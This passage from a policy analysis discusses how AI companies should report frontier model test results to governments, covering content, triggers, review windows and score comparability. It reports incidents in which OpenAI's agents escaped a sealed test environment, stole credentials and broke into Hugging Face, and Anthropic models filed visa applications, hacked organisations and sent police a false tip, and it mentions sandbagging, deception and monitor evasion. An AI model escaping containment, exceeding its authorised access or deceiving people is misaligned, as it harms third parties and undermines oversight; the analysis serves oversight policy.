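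Because 15 questions is a lot, the paper picks out four as offering large benefits for little burden or risk. These cover where the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, what safety measures the company has, which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, and how much of the training process human experts review. These are good questions, but most of the answers would describe procedures. Only the question about capability differences asks directly for test results, and it asks for a broad answer. For a government trying to follow the pace of progress, scores on research tasks belong near the top of the list. The paper puts them lower partly because these tests are hard to run reliably. It also notes that the best models may be close to the maximum score on its two example tests, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, so a company would need to report results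 on harder tests as well.

### Who would see what

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, wrote their scheme while the reporting duty President Biden had imposed was still in force. They divide the information into three groups by who should see it.

Only the government would see information on development and deployment, including current and planned training runs, the data and computing power behind them, and the uses the company expects. Information on risks and harms, and on what the company does about them, would go to the government, other developers and independent experts. The information on risks and harms would include safety test results, incidents, near-misses and evidence of dangerous abilities. The information on the company's response would cover measures such as safeguards, monitoring and staff screening. A developer would receive other companies' information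 only if it contributed its own. The experts would advise officials on what to ask for, and different agencies could take different subjects, so that biosecurity results would go to people who understand them.

The lines between the three groups are blurry, as Kolt and colleagues admit. A technique for making a model follow instructions is a safety measure, but it also improves the product, so a company may not want its rivals to have it. This problem is smaller for reports to the US government, since officials would receive all three groups.

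Much of the scheme is an attempt to answer companies' objections:

- **Trade secrets.** Rivals never see the development information, and companies could send the most dangerous findings to only some agencies.
- **Reputation.** Other developers and outside experts could get reports without the company's name. Officials would get the name, provided they could keep it secure.
- **Rivals who stay out.** Companies could commit to taking part together, perhaps by each paying a deposit that they get back gradually as they report in good faith.
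- **Lawsuits.** Regulation could protect a company from liability that arises from what it reports.

A harder objection to answer is that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some companies from testing rigorously, as Kolt and colleagues note. Protection from lawsuits helps a little, but a company might be more afraid that officials will restrict its model, and then its safest course is not to look too hard for dangerous abilities. Penalties for false reports, which Kolt and colleagues also suggest, don't solve this either, because a company that ran only easy tests can report the results truthfully. The best partial answer is probably for the report to list the tests a company decided not to run, with its reasons, so that officials can at least ask about a gap such as having no biology tests.

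### What companies have promised to tell governments

Most of the large developers have published a safety policy, often called a frontier safety framework, that describes how they test for severe dangers and what they will do about them. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria. A policy got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 50% if it covered the subject moderately well but left important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest standard, with several steps in between. Firm promises scored higher than optional ones. One researcher first assessed the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

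One governance criterion covers sharing information with other companies and with governments.

| Company | Score for sharing with peers and governments |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42 | 90% |
| Amazon | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, NVIDIA | 50% |
| Meta, xAI, Cohere | 25% |
| OpenAI, Microsoft, Naver | 10% |
| Magic | 0% |

Anthropic scored well partly for promising to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs protections stronger than ASL-2, one of the lower tiers in its system. That commitment is unusually firm, but the notices will become less informative over time, because once all of Anthropic's new models need the stronger protections, a notice won't distinguish one from another. G42's score is not much use for judging what US officials can expect, because G42's more detailed information goes to the government of the United Arab Emirates and SaferAI helped write G42's policy.

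Policies with low scores tend to use words like "may" and "aim to". Google DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety. The company decides whether both conditions are met and which authority is appropriate, and it promises only to try to inform them. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's policy. In February 2025 the company promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but by August the wording was "we may notify".

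The 2023 White House pledges had the same weakness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes a promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and other risks. A company that held one meeting a year could truthfully say it was working toward this.

Some of the vagueness is reasonable, since nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do in two years. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also gives companies a legal reason to write "may" instead of "will", because it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own published policy.

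The scores measure wording, which can be a poor guide to conduct. OpenAI scored 10%, yet Charnock and colleagues report that the company gave CAISI's testers non-public versions of its safeguards to attack. xAI, by contrast, committed to sharing its test results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy. They are still a fair guide to what officials can hold companies to, which is very little for most companies.

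### Cyber only, or everything

The June 2026 order covers only cyber capability, and there is a decent case for keeping reports that narrow. Cyber results have obvious recipients who can act on them within days, and testers can clearly tell whether a model has broken into a test network. Measurement is much less reliable in other areas. Even *The Closing Window*, which calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that research on how AI could cause catastrophes is at an early stage. A short cyber report is also easier for a company to agree to.

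A report this narrow leaves out dangerous skills in biology. It could also miss a jump in AI research ability that will produce a model much better at hacking in six months. Poor measurement is a weak reason to leave out a biology result, since the report can carefully explain the uncertainties. The broad view seems right about which subjects to cover. Even a broad list may miss something, because companies mostly test for dangers they have already thought of. Nine of the twelve policies scored 0% for committing to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. So a report needs a place for anything the testers didn't expect.

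Reporting too much causes problems, however. Suppose five companies each test six saved versions of a model every quarter on 50 tests. Officials would receive 1,500 scores every three months, and an important one might go unread for weeks. Kolt and colleagues warn that agencies may lack the capacity to analyse or protect what they receive. Each extra document about a model's weapons knowledge or a company's monitoring also gives spies more to steal. Writing reports also takes time that engineers could spend running tests.

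Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what this reporting would cost a company. Charnock and colleagues didn't calculate it, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models. After that, the company could reuse system cards and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that SB 53 already requires. They also cite a proposal that the depth of a report should depend on how much capability or risk has grown since the last one, so a model that has barely changed would need only a short report.

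It would therefore make sense for a report to cover every subject briefly and add detail only where there is a reason to. The results on the minimum list below should fit in a few pages. The extended list is for a model that is clearly ahead of the company's previous one, has crossed or nearly crossed a danger threshold, or has prompted questions from officials.

| Subject | Minimum list | Extended list adds |
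|---|---|---|
| The model and its use | Which model this is, whether it is released, and what the company uses it for internally | How long it works unsupervised, who has access, and how much of its work on training experts review |
| Cyber | Main result, with the kinds of attack it can carry out | Types of software affected, cost of each attack, and flaws that defenders need to repair |
| Biology and chemistry | Whether it adds materially to existing methods, and for whom | Results for each stage, testers' expertise, and relevant training data |
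| Autonomous action | Longest tasks it completes alone, and any ability to copy itself or avoid monitoring | Full results for each ability |
| AI research | Scores on hard research tasks, and any clear change in the company's own pace | Share of internal model use that goes to internally deployed models, and measures of research speed |
| Safeguards | How often and how quickly testers got past them | Techniques that worked, and the repairs |
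| Behaviour | Any cheating, deception or sandbagging in tests | Whether it notices tests, and how reliable its written reasoning is |
| Company's judgement | Thresholds crossed or nearly crossed, with reasons | Internal capability and safeguard reports, including dissent |
| Gaps and surprises | Important tests not run, and anything unexpected | Plans for follow-up tests |

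## When results should be reported

A complete report can still arrive too late to be useful. If officials learn in May that a model due to go on sale in July can break into hospital networks, they have two months to warn hospitals and get software repaired. If they learn on the day it goes on sale, they may have no head start on attackers. A company and the government therefore need to agree on reporting triggers, the events or dates that make a report due.

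### Eight possible triggers

A model meets the first six triggers in this table roughly in order. A calendar date or an incident can come at any point.

| Trigger | What officials can still do | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | Reserve testers, build harder tests, help protect the future model from theft | Little work, but the plan is commercially sensitive |
| Checkpoint crosses a threshold | Check the result, ask for tighter security, start preparing defences | Repeated testing during training, and some false alarms |
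| First internal deployment | Ask about monitoring and staff access, test the model before outsiders have it | Reporting on an unfinished model, to officials who may dislike what they read |
| Early access for partners | Help choose the partners, start repairing flaws | Partners wait longer, including those who defend networks |
| Public release | Warn likely targets, press for repairs, restrict the product | Very little beyond the system card |
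| Later upgrade | Compare with earlier results, ask for new safeguard tests | Many small reports, unless minor upgrades are exempt |
| Fixed calendar date | Follow the trend, notice a missing report | Regular paperwork, even when little has changed |
| Incident | Limit the damage, warn victims, look for the same fault elsewhere | Legal and reputational risk while the facts are still unclear |

A company planning a training run has no results yet, so it can only send a notice of the run's expected date, size and purpose. It has to update the notice when its plans change, because officials who have reserved testers for the model need the new date. For example, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next big run from November to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended).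 OpenAI also held back its largest planned run after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. Officials also have to keep these notices from the company's rivals.

A checkpoint trigger gives officials the earliest real evidence of what a model can do, but how early depends on how often the company tests. Suppose the threshold in the earlier example is 15 of the 40 practice networks. The March checkpoint got into 13 and the May model got into 22, so the model crossed the threshold sometime between those tests. If the company ran no tests in April, officials can't learn this until May, however quickly the company reports. An agreement that uses this trigger should therefore also set how often the company must test, such as once a month during a large training run.

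A model can also cause trouble before its training ends. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by the company, traces OpenAI's July break-in to events in a training run that began on 7 May. The next day, an agent found it could write files to an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents began using the server as a message board, and on 26 May some of them used it to reach the internet. Officials who knew that a powerful model was in training could have asked how well the company had isolated it, even if a cyber score might not have predicted any of these events.

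The date of a model's first internal deployment is often unclear. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", so staff were using the model while others were still working on it. A practical definition might be the first day that anyone outside the team building the model uses it for research or for the company's own code.

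*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The start of that wait would be a natural time to send the government its test results, because officials could then ask questions before the model began that work.

Later upgrades are easy to overlook because the model may keep its name. In the earlier example, giving the model ten attempts and a set of hacking tools raised its score from 22 to 34 with no further training. A company that adds similar tools to a product has changed what customers can do with it, and the report from its original release is out of date. Reporting every small change would waste time, so a company could report an upgrade only if it raises a main score by an agreed amount, weakens a safeguard or gives the model a new kind of access.

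Fixed reporting dates are useful because nobody has to decide whether something important has happened. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report test scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). A quarterly deadline alone would be too slow for a sudden jump in hacking ability, because a model that crosses a threshold the day after a report could go unreported for three months.

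### Why release is a poor trigger on its own

Release has advantages as the trigger for a report. Everyone can see when it happens, and by then the model is finished and the company has usually written a system card. Release also sharply increases the number of people who could misuse the model. If officials cared only about misuse by customers, a report shortly before release might be enough.

But the risks of theft and of faults in the company's own code begin with internal use. If companies had to report only at release, the government would have had no report to help it with either risk during the six weeks or more when only Anthropic's staff knew about Mythos Preview.

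Some models are never released. OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in attributes much of the activity to a "highly capable, internal-only research model". A rule that requires reporting at release would not apply to that model if OpenAI never releases it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the model either.

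Without an earlier trigger for reporting, officials have to know what to ask. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic in August how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and whether it had told any government body. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply had not addressed the question. Members of Congress can publicise a refusal to answer, but their letters don't oblige a company to respond.

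Late information also leaves officials with worse options. When they became worried about Fable 5 after its release in June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and then imposed export controls, according to Fortune (2026). *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said the government had hastily used a blunt instrument. A month earlier, before the release, officials could have asked for another week of safeguard tests without taking anything away from customers.

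A sensible schedule would use several triggers but only one full report. The company would send a short notice before a large training run. It would send the minimum report when a checkpoint crosses a threshold or within a few days of first internal deployment, whichever comes first. It would send updates, limited to what had changed, every quarter and before partner access, public release or a major upgrade. It would send incident notices separately and much faster. The company would then do most of the writing once, early enough for officials to use it.

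### Access for 30, 45 or 90 days

Officials can read a report in an hour, but they need time with the model to run their own tests. LaCasse writes in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that the only significant change between the May draft of Executive Order 14409 and the signed version was the cut from 90 days to 30. Trump had intended to sign the 90-day version on 21 May but rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. A 45-day period is a useful middle case, though neither version used it.

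There is little public evidence on how long government tests take, so any account of what fits into each window is partly guesswork. A few examples from 2026 help:

- Anthropic started reviewing its test records on 23 July and published its findings a week later, having covered more than 141,000 runs.
- A researcher at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Charnock and colleagues report that this turned up several new vulnerabilities.
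- OpenAI took 36 days to get from its first public statement about the July break-in to a full technical report.

In 30 days, a prepared team could probably run its automated cyber tests, repeat the company's most important results and make one serious attempt to get past the safeguards. If that attempt takes three weeks, about a week is left for the company to fix the problems found and for the testers to check the fixes. This schedule is tight, and it assumes that the secure computers are ready on the first day.

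The extra two weeks in a 45-day window would mostly be useful for a second round of testing. Testers could investigate a surprising score, test the repaired safeguards properly, or bring in a specialist from another agency. The extra time seems well worth having for a model that is clearly ahead of its predecessors.

A 90-day window would allow slower work, such as studies that compare how well people do a biology task with and without the model. For these studies, testers have to recruit participants, run sessions and get experts to grade the results. The window would also give software makers time to repair security flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair one before publishing the details.

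However, 90 days is a long time for an AI company. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and had announced Mythos 5.1 by 25 September, so a 90-day wait would have taken up at least five-sixths of the time between them. A company that waits voluntarily can also lose customers to rivals that don't. A long review can leave defenders worse off too, because some customers would have used the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

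Companies may accept longer waits if their rivals have to wait too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal restriction of 60 to 90 days alongside the company's voluntary 14 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). His proposal concerns using new models to improve AI rather than selling them, but it suggests that much of the harm a delay does to a company comes from falling behind rivals.

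The date a review starts can matter more than its length. The order sets the start of government access by counting back from release to partners. If access to Mythos Preview had instead started on the first day of internal use, at least 42 days before the announcement, a 30-day review would have finished at least 12 days before the announcement. A 45-day review would have delayed the announcement by at most three days, and a 90-day review by at most 48. The testers would have started with an earlier version of the model and needed a few days with the final one, but most of their work could have overlapped with the company's own.

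For a model well ahead of earlier ones, 45 days from first internal deployment looks better than 90 days before release. Officials could ask for more time if they found a specific problem, and a minor upgrade might need only a week.

### Three cases from 2026

The table gives the same five dates for each case. The Mythos case concerns a new capability rather than an incident, so its "event" is the model's first use inside the company.

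| | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Anthropic test model's visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | By early March at the latest | July, after the 4th; exact day unknown | One application in May, 19 in August |
| Company discovery | Unknown | Warning signs in late May; the break-in itself in July, day unknown | Late September |
| Notice to government | Unknown; CAISI was testing by 14 April | Unknown | State Department, 8 October; task force, 9 October |
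| Public notice | April | 21 July | 9 October |
| Full account | Detailed test results before wider release; day unknown | 26 August | Partial account on 9 October, with agencies unnamed |

The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The public record doesn't show when Anthropic first realised this, which is the most important date for the government, or when it first told officials. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) relayed a Politico report on 14 April that CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability. The company may have told officials weeks earlier, or they may have learned at about the same time as everyone else.

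In July, while trying to solve a set of cyber tests, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that should have been sealed off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out on 26 August, together with the technical report and a separate investigation by METR.

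OpenAI had earlier chances to act. An internal team noticed the agents' unauthorised messages in late May, but didn't tell others how significant they were. On 4 July the agents overloaded the package server and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, revoked the stolen credentials and repaired the flaw, but the agents then found another. Sabin (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. A near-miss notice in late May would have reached the government about eight weeks before the public announcement, and might have led someone to ask why the agents could still use the server.

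OpenAI doesn't seem to have realised at first that its agents were responsible for the attack. Willison writes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because they had been used in the attack. It is unknown when OpenAI told the government. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment on 23 July.

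**Visa applications.** During testing, one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the State Department's public website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the dates and reports that the department processed none of the applications. Anthropic notified the department at least 130 days after the first application. Most of that time passed before Anthropic discovered the applications, and it then took roughly one to two and a half weeks to notify the department.

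The task force warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but this addresses only the time between discovery and notification, which was the shorter part of the delay. Even if Anthropic had called the State Department within an hour of finding the applications, at least about 110 days would have passed since the first one. The task force also called notification "not optional" but didn't explain what would happen to a company that failed to notify.

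On 18 July, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, 83 days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police called the delay in both detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 was a small model that had been on sale since 2025, so a rule requiring incident reports only for new frontier models would not have covered the false tip.

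Anthropic had already searched its records in July, looking for models that had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. That review probably wouldn't have caught the May visa application if the test allowed web access, and the other 19 came after the review.

An incident rule therefore needs to cover detection as well as notification. A company could commit to checking its test records at set intervals, perhaps weekly for any model with internet access. Every notice could give both the date of the event and the date the company discovered it, so that officials could tell a delay in noticing a problem from a delay in reporting it. The rule should allow the first notice to be incomplete, because OpenAI needed more than a month for its full account and nobody should have to wait that long to learn that agents have broken into their network.

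### When early notice helped

OpenAI's public announcement in July is the clearest example of a voluntary notice that helped. Two days later, Anthropic began its own review and found that its models had broken into three organisations, with the earliest incidents in April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Those incidents had gone undetected for about three months. Because OpenAI's announcement was public, the case doesn't show what a private notice to officials would have achieved, but it suggests that officials who receive one should quickly warn other developers to look for the same problem.

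Government access to Mythos may have been even more valuable. An official told KIRO 7 that agencies tested the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using it to secure important software. In June, Senator Mark Warner, citing NSA head General Joshua Rudd, said the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that this was an authorised exercise, and that Warner mentioned it to argue for faster testing before release. If the account is right, the government found serious weaknesses in its own networks through an authorised test. But the account is second-hand, the NSA declined to comment, and there is no public record of what the agencies repaired.

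Giving the government early access to a model doesn't prevent every dispute after release. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government before releasing it and received approval, a person close to the company told Reuters, as cited by the Miami Herald. Officials had also made clear that the release would be the first test case for the June order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government still imposed export controls three days after the release. Trump had signed the order only a week before the release, so there was no time for a full 30-day review under it. A longer review might have found the way around the model's safeguards, though testers can always miss something that thousands of users will try.

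### Late and missing system cards

System cards are the only reports whose lateness the public can measure. Four well-known cases from 2025 show how long the delays can be.

| Model | Release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
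| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Not applicable |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

These cases show that companies and outsiders can disagree about whether a card is due, but not how common delays are, since people tend to write about the cards that are late. Google described the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, although the public could already use it. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need its own card because it wasn't a frontier model. A government agreement that used the words "release" and "frontier model" without defining them would lead to the same disagreements. "Release" could mean the first day that anyone outside the company and its contracted testers can use the model, whatever the company calls that version.

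A company that publishes its card late may have sent officials its results privately before then. But if officials rely on the card, a 42-day delay means the model is in public use for six weeks before they can read about its tests. The company might have its results before release and spend those weeks on editing and legal review. If so, it could avoid much of the delay by sending officials the tables of results first and the polished document later.

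### Whether American or British testers go first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK's AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. The institute has tested leading companies' models before release, on a voluntary basis, since its founding in 2023. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

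A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was already policy for every new frontier model. So the request was about the order of testing and didn't forbid British tests altogether.

An institute that receives a model after others do can miss the chance to test it before release. Anthropic gave a group of US organisations access to Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

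The American request is reasonable. If a model can break into government networks, the US government would want to repair its own before more people have access. But if each government needs 30 days and they test one after the other, the developer either waits 60 days instead of 30 or releases the model before the second team has finished. The American team also can't compare notes with experienced British testers while both are working. Giving the US a head start of a few days to check its most sensitive systems, followed by joint testing, would keep most of the benefit with much smaller drawbacks.

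The administration seems to have reversed the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that it had done so and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters by publication, so this account of the reversal relies on one newspaper's reporting. The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's story, less than the 30 days either government would need for a full test.

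## How to present results so that they can be compared

An official who receives reports from two companies will probably want to know whose model is better at hacking. The two models could be equally good even if one company reports a score of 20% and the other reports 89%.

### How equal models get unequal scores

Suppose two companies run the same test of 30 hacking tasks on equally capable models, each with a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Company A gives its model one attempt per task and reports the share of tasks it solves, which will be about 20%. Company B gives its model ten attempts per task and counts a task as solved if any of them works. Each attempt has an 80% chance of failing, so the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Company B therefore reports about 89%.

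Both numbers are accurate. The ten-attempt score is more useful when an attacker can easily retry and can tell when an attack has worked, which is often true of hacking. The one-attempt score is more useful when each failure wastes weeks of laboratory work or alerts the victim.

Officials can't convert a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score, or the reverse. A model that averages 20% with one attempt would score 89% with ten if every task were equally hard for it. If it always solved six of the 30 tasks and never solved the other 24, it would score 20% with either one attempt or ten. The ten-attempt score could be anywhere between 20% and 89%, so a company that runs ten attempts should report both scores.

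Luck also affects the score. Suppose a model solves 6 of 30 tasks, trying each once, for a score of 20%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30, or about 7 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, or 14 points, so the score is compatible with a true ability from about 6% to 34%. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks.

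A margin this wide makes many comparisons unreliable. In the earlier example, a model got into 13 of 40 practice networks in March and 22 in May. That is a rise of 22.5 percentage points, with a margin of about 21 points if the two results are treated as separate samples. Officials can be fairly confident that the model improved, but they can't tell whether it improved a little or a lot. Comparing the two versions network by network would usually narrow the margin, so companies have good reason to keep results for each task.

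If testers run each of the 30 tasks ten times, the margin falls to 4.5 points or less, but only for those 30 tasks. Officials care more about the thousands of real systems the tasks are meant to represent. If the model nearly always solves some tasks and never solves others, the margin for tasks in general could still be close to 14 points.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that evaluators often confuse these two kinds of accuracy and so misstate the uncertainty. NIST tried out, on 22 frontier models and three popular tests, a statistical method that separates the two, and found that it also measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches. A company doesn't need this method to write a useful report, but it should state which kind of accuracy its margin of error refers to.

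### Ten facts that belong with every score

| Fact | How it affects the score or its meaning |
|---|---|
| Model version and checkpoint | The company may have trained the model further since the test |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Tools | Web search or hacking software can turn failures into successes |
| Number of attempts | More attempts raise the score if any success counts |
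| Time and computing budget | A model that ran out of time may have been close to succeeding |
| Elicitation effort | Badly chosen prompts can hide an ability |
| Grading method | A lenient grader accepts answers that wouldn't work in practice |
| Human baseline | A score of 40% is more worrying if experts get 30% than if beginners get 90% |
| Number of tasks | A few lucky successes matter more on a short test |
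| Uncertainty | Without a margin, readers may mistake chance for progress |

If testers elicit a model's capabilities by adjusting their prompts until it does well on a set of tasks, its score on those tasks will be too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to refine the prompts and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. The United States is one of the network's ten members, so American officials have some stake in this guidance.

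On a 30-task test, however, the suggested split, which the network calls a rule of thumb, leaves only six to nine tasks for the final score. A score of 20% would then have a margin of error of 26 to 32 percentage points. Testers can avoid most of this problem by refining their prompts on a separate set of similar tasks.

Most of the ten facts take little space to report. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, covered several in a few sentences of its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biological content filter switched off. The model scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's fixed tests of expert knowledge. SecureBio called the results on longer practical tasks strong but less conclusive.

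### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed public standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It sets out 28 criteria, written after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What the company should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger in question, which scores would suggest it is present or absent, and a sample task |
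| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of tasks, who wrote the answers, who or what graded them, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, and how testers drew out the model's abilities |
| Performance | 3 | Main scores, uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did and who they were, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
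| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely near-term improvement, time for review, and disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. For uncertainty, a company gets half a point for giving a confidence interval and its level, such as 95%. It gets the whole point if it also gives the number of runs and presents the interval clearly in text, a table or a labelled graph.

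All the information has to be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in someone else's paper. Companies can leave out dangerous details if they show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then vouches for those details in the report.

STREAM goes beyond the ten facts by asking what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion, and whether the company decided this before running the test. Officials would find this more informative than a more precise result, because a company that decides in advance that a score below 60% rules out expert-level ability can't easily raise the limit to 70% after the model scores 65%.

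The standard covers tests with fixed sets of tasks, and isn't sufficient for red-teaming or for studies that compare people working with and without a model. It also assesses only how well a company describes its tests, so McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed. A report on a very easy biology test could get full marks, although a careful reader could at least see that the test was easy.

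### How comparable published results are

Even some of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 left out much of what the STREAM criteria cover. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 23 criteria because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives, such as those for human grading and for grading by a model.

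Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample task and fully describing the elicitation. Each report was much weaker than a report combining the best practices of all three would be. No Gemini test even partly met more than five of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best-described Claude tests met 11 of 23.

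The companies also left out different information. For a test of practical virology knowledge, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Reed and colleagues added human scores for all six Gemini tests and found that the model beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the rest. This comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

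The version of a test can change how models compare. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when asked to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which models must pick every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An official who saw only OpenAI's scores would have missed the improvement, and one who compared o3's 59% with another model's 44% on the harder version might have wrongly concluded that o3 was ahead.

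The three people who wrote this study also helped write STREAM, so they are not neutral judges of whether its criteria are right, but they did send their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed.

A much larger study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem is widespread. It covers about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and 635 tests, grouped into 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a measure. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the setting that controls how random the answers are was missing from 93.9%.

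For 180 pairs of a model and a test that both developers and third parties had reported, developers' entries included none of these basic settings, while third parties' entries included an average of 16.6% of them. These figures come from one database, which may lack settings that a company mentioned only deep in a long document. They also cover AI tests of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

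Organisations rarely report results for the same model on the same test, but when they do, the results often differ. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, since a 30-task test can easily produce one that large, and the threshold doesn't account for this. But unless organisations report their test settings, readers can't tell which gaps are due to chance and which come from different test conditions.

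The newest system cards contain more information, but companies still define their measures differently. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits the latest cards and research from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using five indicators of whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. All three companies now publish results on how much this reasoning helps a monitor. OpenAI was the first to include them in a standard release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and later reported a notable decline for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic defines and measures the main concepts differently, so its scores can't be compared with those of the other two companies.

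*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. If one company says that testers got past its filters 2% of the time and another says 10%, the second company may simply have hired better testers.

These studies looked at public documents. The reports that companies send privately to CAISSI could be much fuller, but nobody outside can check.

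### A one-page template

The template below covers one main result. A company would fill in a separate page for each subject it reports. The template uses the practice networks from the earlier example and an invented model called Heron 3. "Standard" means every company gives the same kind of entry, in the same units.

| Field | Entry for Heron 3 | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | Gets into about half of the networks in one attempt, and most of them with tools and repeated attempts | Free text |
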